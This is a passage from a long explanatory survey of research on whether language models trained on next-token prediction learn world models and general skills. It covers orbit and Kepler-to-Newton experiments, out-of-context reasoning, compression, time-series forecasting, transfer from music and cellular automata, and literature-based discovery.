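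They then fine-tuned the model on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

which includes neither the distance nor the second mass. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of the simple method.

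The formulas shouldn't be taken literally, since a search program fitting bad predictions will produce something strange. But they do show that the predictions didn't follow any one simple law. The task was also harder than it looks, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. A model therefore can't infer the mass, and hence the force, from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by providing two true values from each test orbit. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and that model also failed to recover the law. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces for each orbit, so mass hardly mattered.

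A model trained only on orbits has no physics textbooks in its training data, so the researchers also tested three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet around its sun and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the strength at the rest. The prompt called these values "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law from any of them.

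All three models could have stated the law if asked, but they could not recognise that it applied to a column of unlabelled numbers. The result is a useful but limited warning about pattern recognition, because the test covered only five solar systems, the models were not fine-tuned on the task, and much more capable models have since replaced them.

### From Kepler to Newton, with help

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original orbit model had failed because of how its developers had set it up. Positions 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but their tokens start out as unrelated as "cat" and "Tuesday", so the model has to learn from data which of its 7,000 tokens are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned this. It represented a circular orbit as four blurry clouds of points.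 A model will struggle to learn a law that depends on distance if it can't tell how far apart two points are.

They studied this problem with simpler data, in which a point moves back and forth along a line. The quality of the model's spatial map followed the rule

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of position tokens and D is the number of tokens of training data. R² measures how well a straight-line relationship connects the model's map to the real positions, with 1 meaning perfectly. By this rule, a tenfold increase in the number of position tokens requires about 14 times as much data for an equally good map, although the benefit of more data levelled off in larger experiments.

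Liu and colleagues then replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates, so that nearby positions had similar representations from the start. This made small errors build up until the predicted planets flew off into space or fell into the sun, so they also added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the model to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, this model predicted orbits more accurately than the best token-based one for every amount of data they tried.

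When the model could use the last 100 positions, it still didn't learn gravity. Its activations encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. In effect, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along the curve, as Kepler did.

The third change was to let the model use only the last two positions. Newton's laws need no more than that, as a standard approximation shows:

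next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last one bends its path towards the sun. With only two positions to work from, the model can't fit an ellipse and has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The probes then gave the opposite result:

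| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The same general type of network, trained only to predict where a planet will go next, can come to represent the force behind the planet's motion without anyone telling it about forces. The original failure therefore doesn't show that networks can't learn physical laws through prediction.

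But this result gives less support to *next-token* prediction, because the successful model doesn't use tokens. Its design also depended on already knowing the answer. Continuous coordinates and noise are sensible choices for almost any data about motion, but Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions because they knew that Newton's laws require exactly two. Someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know how many positions to use, and couldn't learn it from the loss. The model with 100 positions made *better* predictions than the one with two, so anyone choosing between them by their loss would have picked the Keplerian model.

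The reply also made the problem easier by giving every sun the same mass, whereas the masses varied in the original study. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's speed but not the pull of its sun, so the short window would probably fail if the suns' masses varied. Finding the force with a linear probe also doesn't show that the model would use it in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

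How much this matters depends on what the model is for. The Keplerian model accurately describes the planets in the data, which do move in ellipses, and it would be the better choice for predicting where they will be next month. A Newtonian model would be better for deciding how to steer a spacecraft, because firing the engines changes the orbit and the spacecraft leaves the ellipse that fit its past positions. Pattern recognition can often rely on regularities in past data, but decisions tend to require something closer to a model of what causes those regularities.

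### Facts that no document states

The models so far learned about one small world from scratch. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing language models could combine scattered evidence with what they had already learned. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance or direction between a known city and a place called, for example, "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained small random errors. The place was Paris, which could be inferred only by combining statements.

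The researchers then asked the model to name the hidden city, without showing it any of the statements or letting it reason in writing. It named the right city 56 per cent of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. It could also answer questions about the city's country and local food, although neither appeared in the fine-tuning data.

In another task, the data consisted of inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 19 and 6 for dividing by three and rounding down. The model could often write out the rule, and could work backwards from outputs to inputs. In a third task, the data was a long series of coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90 per cent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that does so 80 per cent of the time. The probabilities that the fine-tuned models gave to each answer showed which coin they had trained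 on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

Fine-tuning worked better than putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, which suggests that the models drew their conclusions during training. But the results were unreliable. GPT-3.5 struggled with slightly more complicated functions, and when the data mixed two functions without naming either, it did better than chance but still poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), tested a related ability. After learning descriptions of several fictional chatbots, GPT-4o could work out which one had produced some of its training examples, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not.

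This experiment comes the closest of these to finding a pattern that people have missed, because the answer appears nowhere in the fine-tuning data. The model has to combine hundreds of weak clues, not just two facts as in the earlier experiments on transcendence. However, these were chat models that had already had post-training, so their success supports the weak version of the claim for next-token prediction more than the strong one.

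It's also unclear how much the models discovered. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated some of the tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. When fine-tuning could change every layer, the model could predict distances but couldn't name the city. The model had some success when fine-tuning could change only one layer. The researchers got similar or better results by leaving the network unchanged and training a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the network's activations whenever the code name appeared.

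Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a representation of a city such as Tokyo, including everything it has learned about it, and that training teaches the model to activate this representation. If so, the model has recognised something familiar under a new name. That could be very useful, for example to recognise a known disease from scattered case notes, but a new disease has no existing representation to activate.

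In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences in five language models. The models link ideas that occur together in training, whether or not they are related. If everyone from an invented town in the training data speaks French and happens to play chess, a model may conclude that a newcomer does both.

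### From toy worlds to human writing

Experiments with toy models can show that next-token prediction can produce a world model, as in Othello-GPT, or that good predictions don't guarantee one, as in the orbit model. They can't show how often a model trained on most of what people have written forms a world model, because that data differs from lists of moves and positions in ways that could make this more or less likely.

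Unlike the orbit model, a language model is trained on written explanations. Its training data contains Newton's law of gravity many thousands of times, along with worked examples and corrections of common mistakes, so it doesn't have to discover the law from orbits. This is a large practical advantage, but it isn't evidence that a language model could discover a new law.

Another difference is the variety of the data. In both the Othello and the taxi experiments, models learned the rules best from random behaviour, which covers far more situations than skilled behaviour does. Human writing is rarely random, and people describe what they did much more often than the alternatives they rejected, so text may resemble the taxi experiment's shortest routes more than its random ones. But text also includes beginners' questions, failed experiments, arguments and detective stories, which together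 cover far more situations than a collection of expert games.

In their taxi paper, Vafa and colleagues also tested ordinary language models directly, using puzzles about how three people are seated in a row. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 for compression. Success on the standard task hid the same kind of inconsistency as in the taxi models, at least in models of that generation.

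Experiments on small models can also wrongly suggest that pretraining doesn't teach an ability, because some abilities appear only in large models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could answer questions about birth years that required linking two facts, without writing down the name of the person who connected them. Most models did little better than guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens, and it mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

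Larger models don't always generalise better, though. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) examined whether models that learn a new fact about some members of a category extend it to the others, as a person might extend a fact about robins to other birds. Models did this more after longer pretraining. But when models of different sizes trained on the same new data, the larger ones did it less, apparently because they could memorise the facts. Results from toy models can therefore overestimate how well large models generalise, as well as underestimate it.

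Most toy models also have to answer immediately, while current language models can write out intermediate steps. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models that had learned to reason in writing before answering were better at drawing conclusions from facts in their training data, including facts of kinds they hadn't practised on. They still had trouble with questions that couldn't be answered by chaining facts together. This again favours the weak version of the claim, because the models needed extra training to make full use of what they had learned from prediction.

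## Tests of text-trained models on data that is not language

Researchers tested Othello-GPT and the orbit models on the same kind of data the models were trained on. A stricter test of how well text prediction generalizes beyond language is to train a model on text and then test it on numbers, pictures, sound or meaningless symbols.

A text-trained model could do well on data that is not language for three reasons. It may be using *knowledge of the world*, for example that people use more electricity in hot weather. It may be using *general sequence skills* that work on any symbols, such as copying, continuing a repetition or working out a rule from examples. Or pretraining may only have given its weights a *better starting point*, so that further training on the new data goes faster.

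These explanations predict different results. Knowledge of the world can help only if the model can tell what the data is about, so the benefit should disappear when meaningless labels replace the names. Sequence skills should still help after that change, and without further training. A better starting point helps only once further training begins, and the advantage may shrink as training continues. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

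### Patterns in arbitrary symbols

In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave language models puzzles made only of symbols. A simple puzzle of this kind is "4 1 7, 1 4; 8 2 5, 2 8; 6 9 3,". The correct continuation is "9 6", because the rule is to swap the first two digits and drop the third. The prompt doesn't explain the rule, so the model has to infer it from the examples in the prompt (in-context learning).

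The researchers generated many such puzzles with a *probabilistic context-free grammar*, a set of rules that a program combines at random. The rules included reversing, shifting, swapping and repeating symbols. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 completed 75 per cent of the sequences correctly, Google's PaLM 74 per cent, and the smallest model tested 39 per cent. These averages include some very easy cases, such as sequences of a single symbol and puzzles where the output is the same as the input, so the 75 per cent score overstates how well the model did on harder puzzles.

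The researchers then replaced the digits with random tokens from the model's vocabulary, so that every 8 might become "falls" and every 9 "Chev". The accuracy of text-davinci-003 fell to 58 per cent, averaged over five random sets of tokens. The meaning of "falls" doesn't help in reversing a sequence and could easily interfere, so this result is good evidence that the model had general sequence skills.

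A harder test used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives about three pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as rotating a shape or filling a gap. Mirchandani and colleagues wrote the grids out row by row as digits.

| Method | ARC puzzles solved (of 800) |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 85 |
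| text-davinci-003, random tokens | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 77 |
| PaLM | 42 |
| Search program with hand-written grid operations | 130 |

Some ARC puzzles may have been in the models' training data. Random tokens make memorised answers much less useful, so the score of 44 is probably closer to what text-davinci-003 could work out without them. But replacing the digits may also have removed information the model could legitimately use, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

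Formatting strongly affected scores. Language models had scored near zero on an earlier version of the test that wrote grid rows without spaces, as in "8686". Many models split this into the tokens "86" and "86", so each token covers two squares. A low score on unfamiliar data can therefore mean that the model never received the pattern in a usable form.

The comparison with PaLM matters for the strong version of the claim because PaLM was a base model, while text-davinci-003 had also been post-trained. PaLM was almost as good on the grammar sequences but solved only half as many ARC puzzles. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show what post-training added.

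### Balancing a pole by continuing a text

Mirchandani and colleagues also used pattern completion to make decisions. In CartPole, a controller pushes a simulated cart left or right to keep a pole balanced upright on it. At each step, the language model received the pole's angle and velocity as whole numbers from 0 to 100 and wrote 1 for left or 2 for right. Each attempt scored one point for every step the pole stayed up, up to a maximum of 200.

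The prompt listed past attempts to balance a pole on a cart in order of score, each with its score written first. It ended with a score higher than any in the list, for the model to continue from. If better scores go with better moves, the most likely continuation is a better attempt than any in the list. The first 100 attempts used random pushes. Over the next 100, several models kept the pole up for longer on average, and text-davinci-003 learned to balance it by rocking the cart from side to side.

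No weights changed during any of this, so the improvement came entirely from predicting the next token. But CartPole is a very simple control problem, with two input numbers and two possible actions. In another task, finding a goal on a 9 × 9 grid, text-davinci-003 consistently succeeded within 50 attempts, while weaker models sometimes repeated the mediocre attempts in their prompts instead of improving on them.

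### Compressing pictures and sound

Good predictors are also good compressors, so compression is a convenient way to test prediction on unfamiliar data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested Chinchilla this way, a Google DeepMind model trained on web pages, books and program code. They cut black-and-white photographs into patches of 32 by 64 pixels (2,048 bytes) and audiobook recordings into pieces of the same size, then compressed each piece by arithmetic coding with Chinchilla's probabilities.

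The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG is a standard format for images and FLAC for sound, while LZMA2 is a general-purpose compressor.

| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
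| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |

Chinchilla, though trained on text, compressed both photographs and speech better than the specialised formats did. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech.) Its compression improved as it got further into each piece, so it was picking up the statistics of that image or recording. It had no further training, so the result can't be explained by text giving it a better starting point for learning from images or audio.

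The small model, which had 3.2 million parameters, compressed Wikipedia better than any of the standard formats, but its codes for photographs and speech were more than twice as long as the original data. A model trained to predict text can therefore do worse than no compression at all on other kinds of data. Chinchilla was far larger and trained on far more varied text, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains its better results on photographs and speech.

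Decompressing Chinchilla's files also requires the model itself, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes. Each test dataset was 1 gigabyte, so the compressed data and the model together come to about 140 times the original size. Chinchilla therefore doesn't save disk space on these datasets, but that matters less for the question of whether learning from text transfers to other data. The weights were fixed before the test, so they couldn't have been fitted to these particular photographs unless copies had got into the training text, which Delétang and colleagues think unlikely.

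In 2026, Greene repeated part of the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using only text. Two of the three datasets came out a year after the models, so the models could not have been trained on them. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, compressed news articles from 2026 to 0.80 bits per byte, while the standard compressor zstd needed 2.47. Even on *Finnegans Wake*, a novel full of invented words, the model needed 2.11 bits per byte, compared with 3.25 for zstd. If the size of the model's weights is included, its total would be smaller than zstd's only for more than about 2.9 gigabytes of news.

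Greene also describes a way to avoid sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical random weights and train them in the same way on each piece of data after it arrives. The total length of the code is the sum of the losses during training, however large the model is. This method measures how quickly a model learns, whereas the ordinary method measures what it has already learned.

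The finding about sound has not held up well outside speech. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied Delétang and colleagues' method to music, birdsong and speech, and FLAC compressed the data better in nearly every case. On one set of bird recordings, FLAC reduced the data to about a sixth of its size and the language model to about a quarter. The clearest exception was a set of spoken digits, which the language model nearly halved and FLAC couldn't compress. Increasing the model from 7 to 13 billion parameters helped little and often made compression worse. Text-trained models can evidently find some structure in sound, but audiobooks were a favourable case for them.

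### How to turn a series of numbers into text

The sharpest dispute about transfer is over *time series*, measurements taken at successive times, such as hourly electricity use or weekly flu cases. Forecasting a time series looks much like predicting text, since both tasks involve continuing a sequence.

Numbers make awkward text, however. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, point out that GPT-3 splits 42235630 into the tokens 422, 35 and 630, and that changing a single digit can produce completely different tokens. Their method, LLMTime, puts a space between digits so that each becomes a separate token, and a comma between measurements. It also drops the decimal point, which is unnecessary if every number has the same number of decimal places. The series 0.61, 6.14, 61.40 becomes

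6 1 , 6 1 4 , 6 1 4 0

Separating digits with spaces helps GPT-3 but hurts Llama 2, which already treats each digit as a token. The method also scales down series with very large values, which would otherwise use up tokens.

To make a forecast, the program has the model continue the series about 20 times and takes the median at each point. The spread of the continuations shows how uncertain the forecast is. Digits suit this task because each one narrows the range of possible values. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to 6 as the first decimal, and then 0.4 to 1 as the second, the probability of 0.61 is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The model can also assign high probability to two separate ranges, such as when tomorrow might be either a normal working day or a holiday. Many standard methods can't represent this because they assume a single peak.

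GPT-3 or Llama 2 came first or second on each of three collections of forecasting tasks, which together contained 29 datasets, without being trained on those series. The competitors included classical statistical methods and neural networks trained for the task. Gruver and colleagues attribute the success to the models' preference for simple and repetitive continuations, which would be a general sequence skill and suits data with daily or yearly cycles. They also found that the models did well on series that couldn't have been in the training data.

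GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to how GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens and to post-training, which seems to have made its probabilities less reliable. This is one of the few cases that seems to favor the strong version of the claim over the weak one, because post-training may have damaged an ability that came from prediction alone.

### Removing the language model

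Other researchers had built a language model into a larger forecasting system. An *encoder* cuts the series into short stretches and turns each one into a list of numbers, which goes into the language model in place of words. A final layer turns the output into a forecast. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) examined three popular systems of this kind, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll. They used *ablation*, which means removing a component to see what it contributes.

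The study compared each system with three simpler versions. One had no language model, and the other two replaced it with a single small layer or block trained from scratch on the time series. Across 13 datasets and two measures of error, Time-LLM lost to at least one simpler version in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. Having three chances to win gives the simpler versions an advantage, and many of the differences were tiny. Even so, a component with billions of parameters ought to produce a clear improvement. On a weather dataset, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the simpler versions took about two minutes.

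Further tests looked for particular benefits of pretraining:

- **Starting from random weights.** In CALF, a language model with random weights, trained on the time series, did about as well as one that had learned from text. When neither received this training, the text-trained model had the lower error in 14 of 16 comparisons, but by at most about 3 per cent.
- **Shuffling the input.** If the language model had contributed an ability to use the order of events, scrambling the series should have harmed the full systems more than the simpler ones. It harmed both about equally.
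- **Training on less data.** With only a tenth of the data, Time-LLM and the version with no language model each came first equally often. CALF lost to the simpler versions in 12 of 14 comparisons.

These results are damaging for the three systems but don't contradict Gruver and colleagues. LLMTime gives the model digits, which appear in its training text, and relies on in-context learning. The systems Tan and colleagues tested feed the model lists of numbers unlike anything in its pretraining and train other components to use the output. A language model might well be able to continue a written series and still add nothing in the middle of such a system.

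### Does it help with enough data?

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that earlier studies used too little data and trained models on one dataset at a time. They trained systems built around GPT-2 on 55 datasets together, then tested them on ten of these and on seven datasets not used in training. The full collection contained over 8 billion measurements.

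In one design, GPT-2's weights stayed fixed, and text-trained weights beat random weights on all 17 test datasets. This is a weak comparison, because a fixed network with random weights mostly scrambles its input, and the system did better on all 17 with no language model at all. The other design is a fairer test because training could adjust GPT-2 as well. There, text-trained weights won on seven of the ten familiar datasets and five of the seven unfamiliar ones. If the two were equally good, one of them would still win at least 12 of 17 comparisons fairly often by chance, so this is suggestive rather than strong evidence.

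The result on unfamiliar data is more encouraging in the design with fixed weights. The system that included the text-trained model had the lowest error on six of the seven unfamiliar datasets, compared with six of the ten familiar ones. Qiu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps most when new data differs from the training data. Their systems also received written descriptions of each dataset, so knowledge of the world could have contributed to the result.

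Two studies reached different results on whether the advantage lasts. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) found that text-trained weights kept a lower loss than random ones throughout training on time series. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) found a large early lead that later vanished. After 128 training steps, one version with text-trained weights had a forecasting error of 20, compared with 155 for the same network with random weights. After 4,096 steps, the errors were similar. The starting-point explanation predicts this convergence. In the same study, a Qwen3 model given the series as text without further training did far worse than any of the trained models, so the success of LLMTime doesn't carry over to every model and task.

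*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* also compared ordinary pretraining with pretraining followed by instruction training. The instruction-trained model was better at language tasks but worse at time series throughout training, and early on it was worse than a model that started from random weights. As with GPT-4, training that makes a model more helpful to people can make it less useful for data other than language.

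The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and hard to interpret, because if researchers remove the language model but also change the encoder or the amount of tuning, they can't attribute the difference in results to pretraining on text. The survey also recommends comparing systems that use language models with forecasters built for numbers.

### Language models against purpose-built forecasters

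Those forecasters have improved a great deal since 2023, so LLMTime's good results that year came against weaker competition. A *time-series foundation model* is pretrained like a language model, but on a large collection of time series, and can then forecast a new series without further training. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports a comparison on 97 tasks in which three such models had lower overall error than every older statistical or neural method listed.

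The newest comparison favours language models. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) contains 37,665 forecasting tasks produced with simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task gives a history of how some quantity, such as the load on a computer, responded to several changes in outside conditions, and the forecaster has to predict the response to one more change. The score is the percentage by which the forecast's error is lower than the error from repeating the last value.

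Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70 per cent. The best purpose-built models scored between 61 and 65 per cent, and XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that was not tuned for the task, scored 43 per cent. None of the models was trained on the simulated systems, so the language models' lead can't come from a better starting point for further training. It could come from skill with sequences or knowledge of how such systems behave. Both language models have had extensive post-training, so their success supports the weak version of the claim.

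The average covers two kinds of test, and the models did much worse on one of them. In half of the design, the final change repeats one from the history, and the models scored between 48 and 85 per cent. In the other half, the final change takes conditions beyond anything in the history, and the models scored between −7 and 50 per cent. A negative score means that repeating the last value would have been better. Someone planning for a heatwave worse than any on record needs the second kind of forecast. More past examples helped, but changing several conditions at once made the forecasts harder still. As with the models that fitted ellipses to orbits, doing well on a familiar range is weak evidence that a model has found the cause.

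WhatIf-Bench also tests a particular kind of task, in which outside conditions drive the result and give a language model something to reason about. The lead there may not extend to a plain series of unlabelled numbers, which gives the model no such information.

### Tables

Much of the data in medicine and business comes in tables, with a row for each patient or customer. The survey *Large Language Models for Time Series* (2024) describes TabLLM, a system that turns each row into text and has a language model classify it, with few or no examples. A row might become "The age is 61. The blood pressure is 150. The patient smokes", followed by a question about heart disease.

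Here, most of a model's accuracy can come from what it already knows about the world. A model that has learned from text that smoking damages the heart can make a sensible guess without any examples. This is very useful when data is scarce, but the model would be repeating what doctors already know rather than finding a pattern in the table. A researcher could separate the two by replacing the column names with meaningless labels, as Mirchandani and colleagues did with digits. If accuracy with no examples then fell to chance but recovered as examples were added, the model would be learning from the data.

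### Learning about images from text

Developers often build models that handle images by connecting an image encoder to a language model and training them together. The language model might contribute only its vocabulary, or it might already have abilities that help with images. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) investigated these possibilities in more than 100 controlled experiments, varying the language model's size and the mix of text in its pretraining before connecting it to images.

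The study separates *perception*, recognizing what is in an image, from *reasoning*, working out what follows from it, such as which shape completes a pattern. The two abilities have different origins and improve in different ways as models grow. Reasoning comes mainly from program code, mathematics and academic writing, and it keeps improving as the model trains on more of them. The researchers used this finding to design a mixture of text for training models that will later handle images, and tested it with a trillion tokens.

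Training on code and mathematics helps a model reason about images more than training on descriptions of scenes does. This suggests that the model transfers largely a general skill rather than a store of facts about how things look, which also fits the findings on how blind people reason about colour. But a text-trained model can't use this ability on images until it has trained with an image encoder, so the result supports only the weak version.

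### Is language special?

If text helps with other data by teaching general skills or providing a good starting point, other structured data might help too. Reid, Yamada and Gu found in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) that pretraining on Wikipedia helped a model learn control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk, from recordings of earlier attempts. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced Wikipedia with artificial sequences. Tokens drawn independently at random helped about as much as Wikipedia, and sequences in which each token depended only on the previous one helped slightly more. Random tokens contain no knowledge of the world and no patterns to learn, so a better starting point seems enough to explain Wikipedia's benefit on these tasks.

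Several studies from 2026 test transfer in the opposite direction, from other data to language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids similar to the Game of Life, but with a small neural network as the rule for updating each cell. Every training sequence came from a new network with random weights. The grid had 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states each, and every block of 2 by 2 cells became one token, which gives 10⁴ = 10,000 possible tokens. The researchers used gzip compression to identify and discard sequences that were too simple. To predict the next token, a model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids, which gives it practice at in-context learning.

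Models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on 164 million of these tokens before ordinary pretraining on text. For the largest model, this lowered *perplexity* on text by about 6 per cent compared with training without the grids. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so the loss fell by about 0.06. The models reached a given loss up to 1.6 times as fast. They also did better than models that used 1.6 billion tokens of text in the preliminary stage, ten times as much data.

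The improvement on reasoning tests was modest. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. All the models went on to train on billions of tokens of text, so a little more text at the beginning added nothing new, while the grids provided a different kind of training. The result therefore doesn't show that cellular automata are better than text for training language models. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only language can teach these skills, and it fits Finzi and colleagues' argument that simple rules can generate data with a lot of learnable structure.

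A later study, *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026), reached a less favourable conclusion. It trained small models on piano music, artificial grammars, cellular automata or protein sequences before training them on English, Dutch and Chinese. Starting with music, grammars or the simpler automata clearly lowered the loss on text, but starting with English Wikipedia lowered it far more. None of the other data reliably improved scores on tests of grammar and comprehension. The two studies' results probably differ because the later study's models had much less language data, which made extra text more valuable.

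### Skills or a better starting point

It is difficult to tell whether a model that learns faster after training on music has useful skills or just well-arranged weights. Veitsman and colleagues measured how much the weights changed during language training:

weight shift = ‖W_after − W_before‖ / ‖W_before‖

W stands for the weights in part of the network, and the bars measure their overall size. A model's loss had improved more when its weights had to change less, with a correlation of 0.96 across types of data. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that the earlier training had moved the weights closer to where language training would take them. This is consistent with a better starting point, but a model that had already learned a useful skill would also need smaller changes.

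Their control condition, training on random numbers, is more informative. It also lowered the loss on text slightly, although the numbers contained nothing to learn, so some of the gain must come from something simpler than skill. Music and grammars helped considerably more than random numbers, and that extra gain needs another explanation, perhaps practice at using information from far back in a sequence. Lee and colleagues also found that most of the benefit of their grids came through the transformer's *attention* layers, which connect each token to earlier ones.

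In *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, Nomura (2026) trained very small models on piano performances, then poetry, then prose. After a short period of training on prose, their perplexity was 17.5 per cent lower than that of models started from random weights. In the largest model, with only about 400,000 parameters, a gap of 5.5 per cent remained when further training no longer helped. The models had to learn new representations for words after the music stage, so at first they predicted text no better than chance, and whatever they had gained from music became useful only through further training. This rules out knowledge of the world as an explanation, but the lasting gap suggests that the earlier training gave more than a head start, at least for models this small.

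These experiments are evidence that language is not the only useful source of general skills, but they are consistent with the claim that text prediction provides such skills. Text has an advantage over music and automata because it can also supply knowledge of the world. A model trained on both text and these other kinds of data can use that knowledge when the data has names and rely on general skills otherwise.

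### Can a language model discover zero?

Most of these tests require a model to find a pattern among familiar elements. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, asked whether a model could also work out a concept missing from its training. They trained models the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. No sum had zero as a term or as the answer, though the digit 0 could appear at the end of a number such as 10. They then tested the models on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

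Some of the models had first trained on ordinary English. To keep arithmetic out of this text, the researchers removed documents with mathematical symbols and wrote most numbers as words. The models could therefore have learned how people use words such as "nothing", but not how to calculate with digits.

None of the models succeeded, with or without language pretraining, and neither did two larger open models with about a billion parameters. When the researchers left out a different digit, models did best with those in the middle of the range, such as 4 and 5, and worst with 0 and 9, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failure. They suggest that a model can place a missing digit between its neighbours but has trouble extending the pattern beyond the end. Performance on WhatIf-Bench similarly dropped when conditions went outside the range in the history.

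When 64 of the 10,000 training sums included zero, the model with language pretraining got more than 60 per cent of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90 per cent. Models without language pretraining needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. Language pretraining therefore helped the models learn the concept from examples, but did not let them discover it without any.

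The test is hard for models this small, which had to answer immediately and couldn't work through the problem in writing. It provides little evidence about what far larger models can discover. Language pretraining helped, possibly because the models connected zero with the word "nothing", but they may instead have learned faster for reasons unrelated to meaning. Zeng and colleagues did not pretrain a model on music or cellular automata for comparison, which would have helped to show whether the benefit came from language or from practice with any structured sequence.

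## Comparisons with human experts at finding patterns and predicting results

Zeng and colleagues' models had to work out a concept that was missing from their training data. The scientific literature may allow an easier kind of discovery, in which all the necessary findings are already published but nobody has combined them.

### Joining two literatures

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the classic example of finding a pattern across separate groups of papers. Papers on Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up, reported that patients tended to have thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that narrowed too easily. Other papers reported that fish oil had the opposite effects. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson read both and proposed fish oil as a treatment. A later trial,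 *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), compared it with olive oil in 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with no underlying disease, but not for those whose symptoms came from another illness.

Researchers call this *literature-based discovery*. It has the same form as working out a composer's birthplace from two experts who each know half the answer, as in Abreu and colleagues' experiments. The hard part is knowing which facts to combine. A list of 10,000 medical topics contains about 50 million pairs, and many of them share an intermediate topic but have no useful connection.

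Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) automated part of this search in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They trained a small network on about 3.3 million abstracts to predict which words appear near which others, a simpler task related to next-token prediction. Training gives each word a list of numbers, its *vector*, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers then ranked materials by how close their vectors were to that of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Some materials ranked highly even though no abstract had mentioned them with that word, because they appeared near other words that also appear near known thermoelectrics.

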